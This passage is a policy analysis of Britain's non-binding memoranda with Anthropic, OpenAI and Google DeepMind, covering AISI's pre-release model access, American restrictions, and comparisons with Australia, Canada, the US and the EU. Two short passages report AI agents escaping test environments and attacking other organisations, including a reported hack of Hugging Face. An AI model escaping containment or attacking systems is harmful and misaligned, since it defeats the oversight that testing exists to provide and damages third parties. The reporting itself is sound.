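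David Reed, a Conservative MP, asked whether ministers had talked to their American counterparts about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, and about proposals to let the US government halt AI development temporarily. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, replied on 3 December in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) that AISI had strong ties to Anthropic and other developers, and still tested "the world's most capable models" before deployment.

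Ministers are not supposed to mislead Parliament, so Elmore's answer is fair evidence that some testing before release was going on, but it does not show how much. Elmore named no model and did not claim that AISI tested all of them, whereas Narayan had said in August that it had access to "almost every" Western one. The answer would be accurate whether AISI had tested every major launch since October or only two. The government had already refused in January to give a running commentary on which models AISI could see, so the vagueness is normal and is not evidence that something was wrong.

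### The launches of 22 September and November

Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats these as the models at issue and describes the episode as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. This goes further than the evidence he cites. Politico reported a request to hold new models until American officials had tested them. If that testing ended before 22 September, the companies could have given the models to AISI before the launch without going against the White House. Neither company answered Kelly's questions. According to Stan's summary, the only model Politico identified as withheld was Mythos 5.1.

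It is therefore unknown whether AISI had access to Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna before their public release, or to the models that the companies launched in November. Early access to the November models is more likely because the request was apparently no longer in place by then, but Elmore's general assurance does not confirm it for any particular model.

TNW proposed a sensible test in September. If Anthropic's next frontier model reached AISI before release, Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception. If it didn't, and OpenAI did the same, AISI would have lost the access its work depends on. Anthropic launched a new model within weeks, but the public still does not know whether AISI received it before release. AISI could answer that without revealing its findings by publishing a list of the models it had tested before release, perhaps some months late to protect commercial plans.

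### The companies' conduct and their memoranda

| Company | What its memorandum offers AISI | Known conduct | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Continued joint research, with no promise of access | Did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 before release | Its reason; whether AISI had Opus 5.5 or the November models early |
| OpenAI | A possible expansion of the partnership | Gave AISI GPT-6 Astra before release | Whether it held back any later model |
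| Google DeepMind | "Priority technical access" | No report that it withheld a model | Whether the White House asked it to |

Anthropic kept to its memorandum, which covers joint research but not testing before release. Lack of access to one model does not end that research, particularly if, as the Cabinet Office insisted, AISI and the company were still working together. British officials could fairly complain that Anthropic had departed from its earlier practice, or from the promise companies made at Bletchley in 2023, but they would have had trouble showing that it had breached the memorandum.

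Everything about AISI in OpenAI's memorandum is optional. OpenAI therefore did more than the memorandum required when it handed over Astra, and could have withheld every model since without violating the text.

These two companies had signed similarly weak memoranda, but within three days one gave AISI its most powerful model before release and the other did not. The wording of the memoranda doesn't explain the difference. The companies' relations with Washington are a more likely cause. Anthropic's were much worse, and its previous Mythos model had been under an export ban.

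Google's case would be the most revealing, because Google had made a promise it could break. Politico named only OpenAI and Anthropic as having received the request. Only Butcher's summary of the Telegraph article mentions Google. It lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models AISI could see again, which implies that AISI had lost access to them. The Reuters summary of the same article mentions "developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic", which neither includes Google nor rules it out.

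Indirect evidence suggests that the policy could have applied to Google. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google agreed in May, alongside Microsoft and xAI, to let the US government test its models. In August the administration met technology leaders to finalise a security review for "closed" models, whose weights the developer keeps private. A second-hand summary, TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), lists Google among the main developers of such models. An American policy on "every new frontier model" would also include Gemini if the official meant the phrase literally. None of this shows that anyone asked Google to keep a model from AISI.

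The dispute reveals much less about the DeepMind memorandum than about the other two, because the evidence does not show whether the White House asked Google or, if it did, how Google responded. If Google was asked and agreed, the strongest promise in the memoranda failed the first time it was inconvenient to keep. If Google refused, the promise may have had considerable value. If the White House never asked, the episode did not test the promise.

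The dispute does show that no British memorandum can release an American company from an American order. A binding contract could not do so either. This limit applies to DeepMind's memorandum because Google LLC, which signed it, is in California. A directive like Lutnick's would be particularly awkward for Google, because it would presumably bar many of DeepMind's researchers in London from the models they were building. That might make Washington more reluctant to issue one, which would give Britain some protection that doesn't come from the memorandum.

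In the remarks quoted at the time, neither Narayan nor the Cabinet Office appealed to a memorandum. They had nothing to appeal to with Anthropic and OpenAI. But the memoranda may still have helped in private, for example if a company's lobbyists told the White House that they had an agreement with Britain and wanted to honour it. It is unclear whether Washington made the same request of Microsoft or xAI, which have no memorandum with DSIT. If it did, and they behaved just as the signatories did, that would suggest the memoranda made no difference.

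### One decision or a lasting policy

In early September, TNW described the least worrying interpretation without endorsing it. On this view, Anthropic had withheld one model, and AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and Astra showed that access was otherwise good. The Cabinet Office made a similar argument, pointing to Astra. This interpretation was reasonable given what people knew at the time, but Politico's report badly weakened it, because the White House had asked two companies about new models in general and a White House official described a policy.

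Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had already argued that the Mythos decision was only the start. In his view, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of safety institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He wrote that any British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious".

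RUSI had reached a related conclusion in June, before the dispute over Mythos 5.1. It argued that governments were making access to frontier models a national security matter that a few officials settle out of public view. It also noted that a company already in trouble with Washington has little power to refuse a request described as voluntary, which closely matches Anthropic's position in September.

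The reported reversal counts against the strong version of this view. A government with a settled policy of putting its own tests first would not normally drop it within weeks because an ally complained. Chatham House's description of American policy in July as volatile fits the whole year better. Between 12 June and 11 October, Washington banned foreign access to two models, allowed one back for selected Americans, lifted the ban, asked for new models to be kept from AISI and then apparently withdrew the request.

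But McBride could still be right about the part that matters most to Britain. At each of those steps, American officials assumed they could decide who saw an American company's model, and as far as anyone knows, the companies went along. The October decision favoured Britain, but Washington made that decision too. Narayan's remark about permanence suggests he sees it the same way. AISI would be wise to expect more interruptions and to keep up work that does not need permission, such as its tests of open-weight models.

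Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, offered a different explanation, that Britain was being punished for regulating online speech. American officials had already linked technology to online safety rules in the talks over the suspended Tech Prosperity Deal. But the official who spoke to Politico gave a different reason, and there is no evidence that Britain changed its speech laws to regain access.

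### Whether compulsion would have helped

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights over AI, concluded from the Mythos 5.1 decision that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory. Anthropic could leave AISI out because no British law required the company to include it.

A law would have needed careful drafting to cover this case. A duty to test models before their release in Britain would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. But Fable 5.1, which is the same model, was on general release, so Parliament could have made access to the underlying model, with looser safeguards, a condition of selling Fable 5.1 to British customers. This would have given Anthropic a reason to resist an informal American request, or at least something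 to cite when explaining to the White House why it could not comply.

A British law requiring access would not have worked against the June directive. If British law had required Anthropic to show AISI a model and American law had forbidden it, the company would probably have obeyed the government that controls its home market and withdrawn the product from Britain, leaving both AISI and British customers without it. The European Union has greater legal power over AI companies, but this has not guaranteed quick access for all its agencies. ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and did not have Mythos 5.1.

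Narayan told Reuters in August that he would consider regulation if voluntary testing stopped being enough to protect the public. According to Butcher's preview of the October speech, he planned to warn that frontier companies could not be left to regulate themselves, and to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to tighten the duties of critical infrastructure operators to report breaches involving AI. Those changes would not oblige a developer to give AISI a model. Newton-Rex therefore has a strong argument against relying on voluntary testing to control companies, but a British law would be much less effective against the US government, which seems to have caused most of the trouble.

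### Whether diplomacy won the access back

British ministers prefer to credit their own work for the reversal. The Telegraph attributed it to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, and Butcher called it a big win for the country. Narayan credited close work with the Americans and a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles.

AISI's ability was a decent argument for British access. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. If he was right, Washington was keeping American companies' models from a team that might find dangers CAISI had missed. OpenAI and Anthropic had both changed their safeguards because of AISI's findings in 2025, so losing its testing could hurt them too.

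The timing fits this account, but most of the testimony comes from people who benefit from it. The White House gave Reuters no explanation. American officials had said the delay was to secure systems they were worried about, and they may have finished doing so. They may also have become more supportive of safety measures generally. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, and Reuters took both developments as signs of a softer position. Lobbying could have worked because it came at a good moment, in which case the same arguments might fail at the next launch.

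## How other governments' arrangements with the same companies compare

AISI might have got more from some other governments' approaches to AI developers than it did from DSIT's memoranda. Australia and Canada signed memoranda much like the British ones, but the United States has testing agreements that provide for access to models before release, and the European Union has a law that officials can enforce with fines.

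| | Australia and Anthropic | Canada and Cohere | United States and five developers | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has legal duties | Nobody | Nobody under the memoranda | Probably nobody | Any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU |
| Access before release | Not in the text | None announced | Yes | Doubtful for models still in development |
| Data shared | Anthropic's data on how people use Claude | None announced | Test findings and feedback | Whatever information the Commission lawfully requests |
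| Investment | Data centres under consideration; A$3 million in credits announced alongside | Up to C$240 million of public money, agreed earlier | None | None |
| Duration | None given | None announced | None announced | Until lawmakers change the Act |
| Remedy for a broken promise | None | None under the memoranda | None announced | Fines, and limits on sale |

### Australia

Amodei signed Anthropic's memorandum with Australia on 1 April 2026, over a year after the British one. The text published by the Australian Government (2026) is more specific than DSIT's in a few places. Both governments are to get Anthropic's data on how people use its models, but the Australian text also lists the industries to study: natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. It says Anthropic "will align" its Australian operations with the government's published expectations for data centres,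 a commitment that an outsider could check and that has no equivalent in the British memorandum.

The Australian text may also clarify the phrase "securing the supply chain" in the British one. Australia's section on supply chain security covers only forecasting how much infrastructure AI will need and making the country a regional hub. If Anthropic meant the same thing in Britain, the phrase referred to having enough data centres and had little to do with espionage.

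The Australian text is vaguer on safety than the British one. It provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with Australia's AI Safety Institute, whereas the British text continues research already under way. The Australian text also names no first project in public services, while DSIT and Anthropic at least settled on online access to government information.

The Australian disclaimer is better because it rules out preferential treatment in grants and regulatory decisions as well as procurement, while DSIT's memorandum with Anthropic mentions only procurement. Critics of the British memoranda worry about favours in policy, so DSIT could usefully have copied the Australian wording, though it would have been no more enforceable than the rest of the memorandum.

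Neither text sets a term or mentions testing before release. But in April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would share findings on new capabilities and risks with the Australian institute and take part in joint evaluations. It said this mirrored its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, where "early access" had helped governments. Anthropic was therefore describing early access as part of its relationship with Britain, although its memorandum with Britain doesn't include it. Five months later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI.

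Anthropic announced A$3 million alongside the memorandum, in credits for using Claude, shared among four research institutions. Credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, and they bring in new users. Anthropic was still only "exploring" investment in Australian data centres.

### Canada

Cohere announced its first Canadian memorandum together with its British one in June 2025. The Canadian text also covered data centres, as BetaKit reported, and research with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. A second Canadian memorandum, on using Cohere's tools in government, followed in August. *Ottawa will look at Cohere's tools* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that it was non-binding and came with no money. A minister's spokesperson said it would include "discussions around potential future testing or evaluation", which, like the British wording, is well short of a commitment to buy.

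Canada had already committed money separately, finalising up to C$240 million in March 2025 for Cohere's C$725 million computing project, about a third of the cost (Government of Canada, 2025). *Strategic Response Fund*, a statement from Canada's industry department (ISED), describes Cohere as the anchor tenant of a new facility in Cambridge, Ontario, in partnership with CoreWeave, an American cloud company. Even a country that backs its own AI developer may therefore need an American firm to supply the computing power.

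A government that is paying for part of a project can usually hold some money back if the company doesn't build it. DSIT had no such leverage when OpenAI paused Stargate UK. Canada had this leverage because of its funding, and would have had it without signing either memorandum.

Canadian officials were unusually open about what the company gains. The same spokesperson told BetaKit that showing the government was considering homegrown technology "helps build their global credibility" and supports exports (*Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses*). The minister responsible for procurement, who signed the August memorandum, wanted the state to be "a strong market for Canadian AI solutions" (Government of Canada, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*, 2025). This makes sense as support for a domestic company, but it is a weaker reason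 for Britain to sign with OpenAI, which is already well known.

### The United States

The American agreements are much clearer about access than the British ones. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the memoranda that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024. Each set up a framework for the institute, now CAISI, to receive major new models "prior to and following their public release". The two companies' later memoranda with DSIT contain no equivalent provision.

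CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements, which a spokesperson described to Axios as "updated MOUs". In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. DeepMind's promise to give AISI "priority technical access" lacks this kind of detail. But "frequently" describes what developers tend to do, and NIST announced no penalty for a company that stops.

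President Trump's executive order of June 2026 has no more legal force over developers. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a "voluntary framework" and rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The 30 days for American tests come before release to "other trusted partners" as well as to the public, so AISI would have to wait even if it counted as a partner.

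The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that there are no established criteria for trusted partners, and that the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for including a model and decides which models meet it. The White House finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

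A company could legally refuse all of this, but refusing its home government is risky. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the June export ban on Anthropic. A developer that turns down a voluntary test is therefore refusing a department that can stop it from serving foreign customers. The Pentagon can also make it harder for a company to win defence work, as Anthropic had found.

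Competitors' participation adds to the pressure. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice once most of an industry joins, and that companies that stay out then risk informal pressure and damage to their reputation. These pressures help explain why Anthropic appeared to go along with the White House's request in September to keep new models from AISI. Britain can also make requests of Anthropic, but it has much less to threaten the company with.

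On 29 September Trump went further with a two-page accord signed by leaders of six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside evaluator and oversight by a board committee. DSIT's memoranda contain nothing as specific about how a developer should run itself. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, much as Rose and Frank's agreement with Crompton was binding in honour only.

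Better access has not made CAISI a better source of public information. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Former officials said the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report there informally, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials were to move there. The administration has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The public can currently learn more about how dangerous American models are from AISI, even though the companies have made it weaker promises.

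### The European Union

Unlike a memorandum of understanding, the EU's AI Act applies to companies whether or not they have agreed to it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The rules apply wherever a company is headquartered, and refusing a request for information is itself punishable, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

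The Commission can also evaluate a model through its API or source code. Its request for access must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for failing to provide access (SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*). The Commission can then ask the company to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)).

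On paper, the EU AI Act solves most of the problems with DeepMind's promise to AISI, which has no deadline and no penalty. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they go on the market, the stage when AISI's testing is most useful. The Next Web reports that the Commission can demand an evaluation before a model's release in the region. That claim is easier to accept for a model already on sale in America than for one still in the laboratory.

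The Commission may soon find out how far the exemption goes. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. People familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers this. The Commission's spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information".

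### ENISA's wait for Mythos

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got a Mythos model only in September 2026, five months after AISI published its tests of Mythos Preview. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament pressed for ENISA to get access, and Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the model with members, citing short notice. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed" once the new powers started in August.

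Before the powers took effect, Anthropic agreed to give ENISA access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the company would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, its programme that gives selected organisations early use of the model. The two sides then had to agree how ENISA could use Mythos securely, and were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The American export ban came during these talks. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5.

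ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 through negotiation, and the AI Act gives the power to evaluate models to the Commission. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* therefore gives the Act too much credit when it presents the testing as an early example of the Act at work. The prospect of enforcement may have led Anthropic to agree sooner, but the Commission has not said whether it did.

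Staff shortages could also limit what the Commission does with its powers. The AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report recommending at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. According to Techzine, the Commission and ENISA are still working on a secure platform for testing advanced models, due by the end of 2026.

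### Which contrasts hold up

Four cases are too few to show how much a legal document affects access. The EU can threaten a company's sales in a far larger market than Britain's. The US government is dealing with companies based in its own country, Canada was funding a Canadian company, and AISI has more money for testing than CAISI. Any of these could explain a difference in access that seems to come from better drafting.

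ENISA's access to two models offers a fairly controlled comparison, because the agency, its staff and the law were the same in both cases. ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, but waited more than three months for Mythos after Anthropic agreed in principle to provide it. The developer's willingness and American restrictions on Mythos explain the difference better than anything in European law. AISI had only a vague memorandum, yet it tested Astra before its release.

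The EU has a strong statute and AISI relies on companies' consent, but neither ENISA nor AISI had access to Mythos 5.1 in September. American influence over American models seems to matter more than either arrangement. However, the Commission is not known to have formally demanded the model, so this does not show that its powers would have failed.

DSIT could at least have asked for the wording on access before release that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in non-binding memoranda with the United States. The companies may have agreed only because their home government asked, but DeepMind's promise to AISI suggests that a foreign government could get something similar. A clear clause would have let MPs show that Anthropic had departed from its memorandum, which they cannot do with the present text, though the clause would not have forced the company to hand over Mythos 5.1.

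Only the EU can legally penalise a company for refusing access, and this power doesn't depend on the size of its market or testing team. A British law modelled on the AI Act would let UK officials penalise companies too, but to guarantee that AISI could test models before release, Parliament would have to extend the law to models still in development.

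## What each side gives and gets, according to ministers, companies and critics

Ministers and companies both present the memoranda as an exchange, but most of what each side offers has no price. The companies offer access to their models, engineers' time, free use of their products, and the prospect of offices and investment. The state offers ministers' public support, introductions to departments, possible sites and data, and testing by AISI.

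| Who gives | What | Known price | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Ministers' endorsement | None | Given at signing |
| State | Entry to departments | None | Anthropic's GOV.UK pilot; no OpenAI trials at DSIT after seven months |
| State | Sites for data centres | None | OpenAI paused Stargate UK |
| State | Public data | None | DSIT says OpenAI gets none; DeepMind is to help choose datasets for research |
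| State | AISI's testing | About $80 million a year for all of AISI's work | AISI found faults in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards |
| Companies | Access to unreleased models | None | Frequent, but Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 |
| Companies | Staff time | None; DSIT valued the GOV.UK pilot at £0 | Months of work with AISI |
| Companies | Credits for using models | Up to £200 million | Promised to a biosecurity laboratory in October 2026 |
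| Companies | Offices and jobs | None in the memoranda | OpenAI was due to hire in London |
| Companies | Investment | None in the memoranda | Large pledges, mostly unconnected with the memoranda |

Ministers gave their endorsement in full when they signed, before the companies had done any of the new work. A company can immediately cite that endorsement to customers and other governments, and a minister cannot easily withdraw it if the work produces nothing.

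AISI's testing, whose results the companies get free, is the only state contribution with even a rough cost figure. AISI costs about $80 million a year, judging by the Associated Press's comparison with CAISI's budget. That sum covers all of AISI's research, so testing one company's models costs an unknown part of it.

Offices and investment are the hardest items to credit to the memoranda. The Stack's *Much "may" and London summer hiring in OpenAI's deal with the UK* found no firm commitments from OpenAI, but noted that the company was due to hire in London in 2025. OpenAI had opened an office there in 2023, so it might have hired anyway. *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (Koopman, 2026) covers NVIDIA's $250 million for British AI safety research, but neither of NVIDIA's memoranda mentions safety research. OpenAI and Microsoft both pledged money to AISI's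 Alignment Project, according to Capacity's *UK launches £40m moonshot AI lab to challenge the US and China*, and Microsoft did so without a memorandum.

### The case for the memoranda

Starmer gave the basic argument for this approach in early 2025, when he said Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". Officials can't understand the newest models without the companies' help, because no British law obliges a developer to hand one over. A voluntary agreement is an easy way to ask for that help, and a company is more likely to sign one that carries no penalties. On this view, the help justifies the vague wording.

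AISI's record is the best support for the argument. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release and recruiting technical experts into government on lower salaries than industry pays. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. But AISI began this work before the first memorandum, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its access to unreleased models has been under threat.

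Officials said the OpenAI agreement would speed up the responsible use of generative AI in public services, according to City AM's *Labour’s OpenAI deal lacks transparency*. Seven months later, DSIT could not identify any trials under the agreement, although the Ministry of Justice had bought ChatGPT by then.

Companies put more weight on the relationship itself. In a letter on 4 December refusing a request from Parliament, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland wrote that the company greatly valued its partnership with the government, including its work with AISI (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

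Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. White replied that the redacted passages were commercially sensitive and could help other developers, but she accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

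Anthropic's memorandum does not help Byrne, because the data it mentions is about how people use Claude. Neither he nor White said whether AISI had seen the full report. If it had, the state would know more than Parliament does, as is common when arrangements depend on confidence between officials and a company.

### The criticism and the government's replies

Onwurah called the OpenAI text "very thin on detail". Computing reports that she hoped the government had learned its lesson from Horizon, the faulty Post Office accounting system behind the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of sub-postmasters. She also said the public was not convinced that the technology giants were on its side.

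DSIT replied that OpenAI would get no access to government datasets and that any future decision, including on procurement, would go through "the usual robust processes". This addressed Onwurah's worry about data but not the missing detail in the text, which she was right about. The lack of detail does little harm if officials later publish a proper contract. The risk is greater with work that comes before any paid contract, such as Anthropic's free pilot, because MPs have less to examine.

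Wayne Holmes, who studies AI and education at University College London, objected to signing a memorandum with an AI company at all. He called it "just crazy" and accused policymakers of believing hype. The rapid progress of AI since July 2025 has weakened his argument about hype, but it does not show whether a particular department gets better results from a particular product.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, has focused on what happens after public bodies adopt these products. In *Troubling or trusted*, Parker raises the issues of lock-in and value for money. She argues that scrutiny is essential to public trust and that more transparency is the first step towards it. She also wants stronger procurement rules for AI.

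The government's answer to concerns about lock-in is mostly technical. GDS has already replaced OpenAI's models with Anthropic's in GOV.UK Chat, which is good evidence that it can switch suppliers. The jobseekers' assistant may be harder to move because it remembers users' circumstances. Critics of NVIDIA's investment raised a broader concern about the country's dependence on American technology. Switching from one Californian company to another doesn't reduce that dependence, because departments are still subject to decisions made in Washington.

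In late 2025, Parker's institute also surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,928 UK adults, asking only about the regulation of AI. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 84% were concerned that, in regulating AI, the government was "putting the needs of the technology sector ahead of the public".

CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* describes the same 84% as fearing that the government would prioritise its "partnerships with large technology companies", but the wording Parker quotes does not mention partnerships. The poll is therefore evidence about trust in regulation, not about public opinion of the memoranda, which many respondents had probably never heard of. Parker's article also appeared two days before Google DeepMind's memorandum.

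The wording may have inflated the figure, because few people would say they were unconcerned about a government neglecting the public. But other answers in the same poll point the same way:

- 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest.
- 82% supported mandatory safety testing, which no memorandum provides.
- 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries on AI if that meant lighter rules.

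The government does not seem to have replied to the poll directly. Its nearest answer came in December 2025, when Kendall told MPs, in a statement Parker quotes, that there would be no "big all-encompassing bill" on AI. Kendall preferred to identify specific areas that needed regulation. That position is coherent, but it would not reassure someone who feared that companies were influencing which areas were chosen.

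By autumn 2026, critics in Parliament were more concerned with voluntary cooperation as a whole than with the wording of the memoranda. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In a letter to Narayan on 4 September, Onwurah asked whether the government still considered companies' voluntary commitments sufficient (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

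*Guardrails for growth* (2026), the November report from Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls AISI's work "invaluable" but notes that AISI is not a regulator. It concludes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The report lists ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of a legal power to obtain models and of a power to stop a release. It suggests that Britain might need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

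Narayan (2026) told Byrne in September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) three weeks later, was more definite about AISI's own role, stating that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to help industry develop better practices. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes a government struggling to agree how far the rules should go. By convention, ministers have two months to respond to a select committee, so their formal reply to Byrne's report is due in January 2027.

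### Meetings and jobs

Critics also suspect that the two sides are too close. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that published records of ministers' meetings showed Kyle dining with Altman in March and April that year, before they signed the memorandum. It also reported that the two had discussed giving everyone in Britain the paid version of ChatGPT, which could have cost up to £2 billion. Kyle reportedly never took the idea seriously, and nothing came of it.

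The lists of ministers' meetings are weak evidence of influence. They usually give only a date, a name and a few words about the purpose, so they cannot show what anyone asked for or whether the minister agreed. Ministers would also be expected to meet a company before signing an agreement with it. The lists are more useful for comparing who gets ministers' time. Spotlight on Corruption, for example, found that businesses dominated ministers' meetings on data centres.

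The best-documented job move is that of Matt Clifford, who wrote the Action Plan and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. He joined Anthropic in September 2026 as managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. Onwurah called his plan to keep his ARIA post "a clear conflict of interest".

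In a letter to Onwurah, the science minister, McDonald (2026), set out what had happened:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Officials learned that Clifford intended to join Anthropic |
| August | They agreed that he could stay at ARIA if he kept out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic |
| 2 September | Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became public |
| 6 September | Clifford decided to resign from ARIA |
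| 6 November | End of his transition period as chair |

Clifford wrote that he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Stan (2026) writes in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that the same facts fit both accounts, and that it matters more that a government department had already approved the arrangement. Onwurah said questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

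During the transition period, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight. Clifford also had to stay out of decisions about the wider AI sector that might benefit Anthropic disproportionately. This restriction covers indirect conflicts that ordinary recusal tends to miss. McDonald defended the safeguards but asked officials to consider strengthening the department's procedures.

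openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) argues that British start-ups now have to compete with a very well-connected lobbyist who was supposed to be their champion. That is a reasonable concern about the future, since Clifford knows the officials and their plans. There is no evidence that he wrote the Action Plan to suit Anthropic. The company's own memorandum is the one that follows the plan least closely, and he joined twenty months after the plan came out.

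Former ministers have taken similar jobs. Sunak advises Anthropic, and George Osborne, the Conservative chancellor from 2010 to 2016, joined OpenAI to run OpenAI for Countries, the programme behind Stargate UK. Restrictions on former ministers' jobs last two years, so they no longer applied to Osborne, who had left government more than nine years earlier. Companies presumably hire such people partly for their contacts, but employment records don't show whether those contacts changed any decisions.

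Company staff also help the government allocate research funding. In March 2026 the government offered £40 million for a laboratory doing fundamental AI research. MLex's *UK government creates lab for fundamental AI research, new capabilities* (2026) reports that Raia Hadsell, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, would lead the panel assessing applications. She is highly qualified, but the laboratory is meant to rethink how AI tools are built rather than just enlarge existing ones, so a successful applicant might end up competing with DeepMind.

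People move between the companies and AISI too. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI. AISI would struggle to test frontier models well without people who know how developers build them. A tester who hoped to return to a company might judge its models too leniently, but AISI's published findings on GPT-6 Astra were less favourable than OpenAI's own summary, which is some evidence against such leniency. The government publishes its advice on new jobs only for ministers and fairly senior officials, so outsiders cannot easily count how many AISI researchers leave for the companies they tested.

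On 13 October 2026, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told Byrne's committee that they had left over safety concerns. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records that MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked how the companies worked with AISI.

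### The biosecurity laboratory

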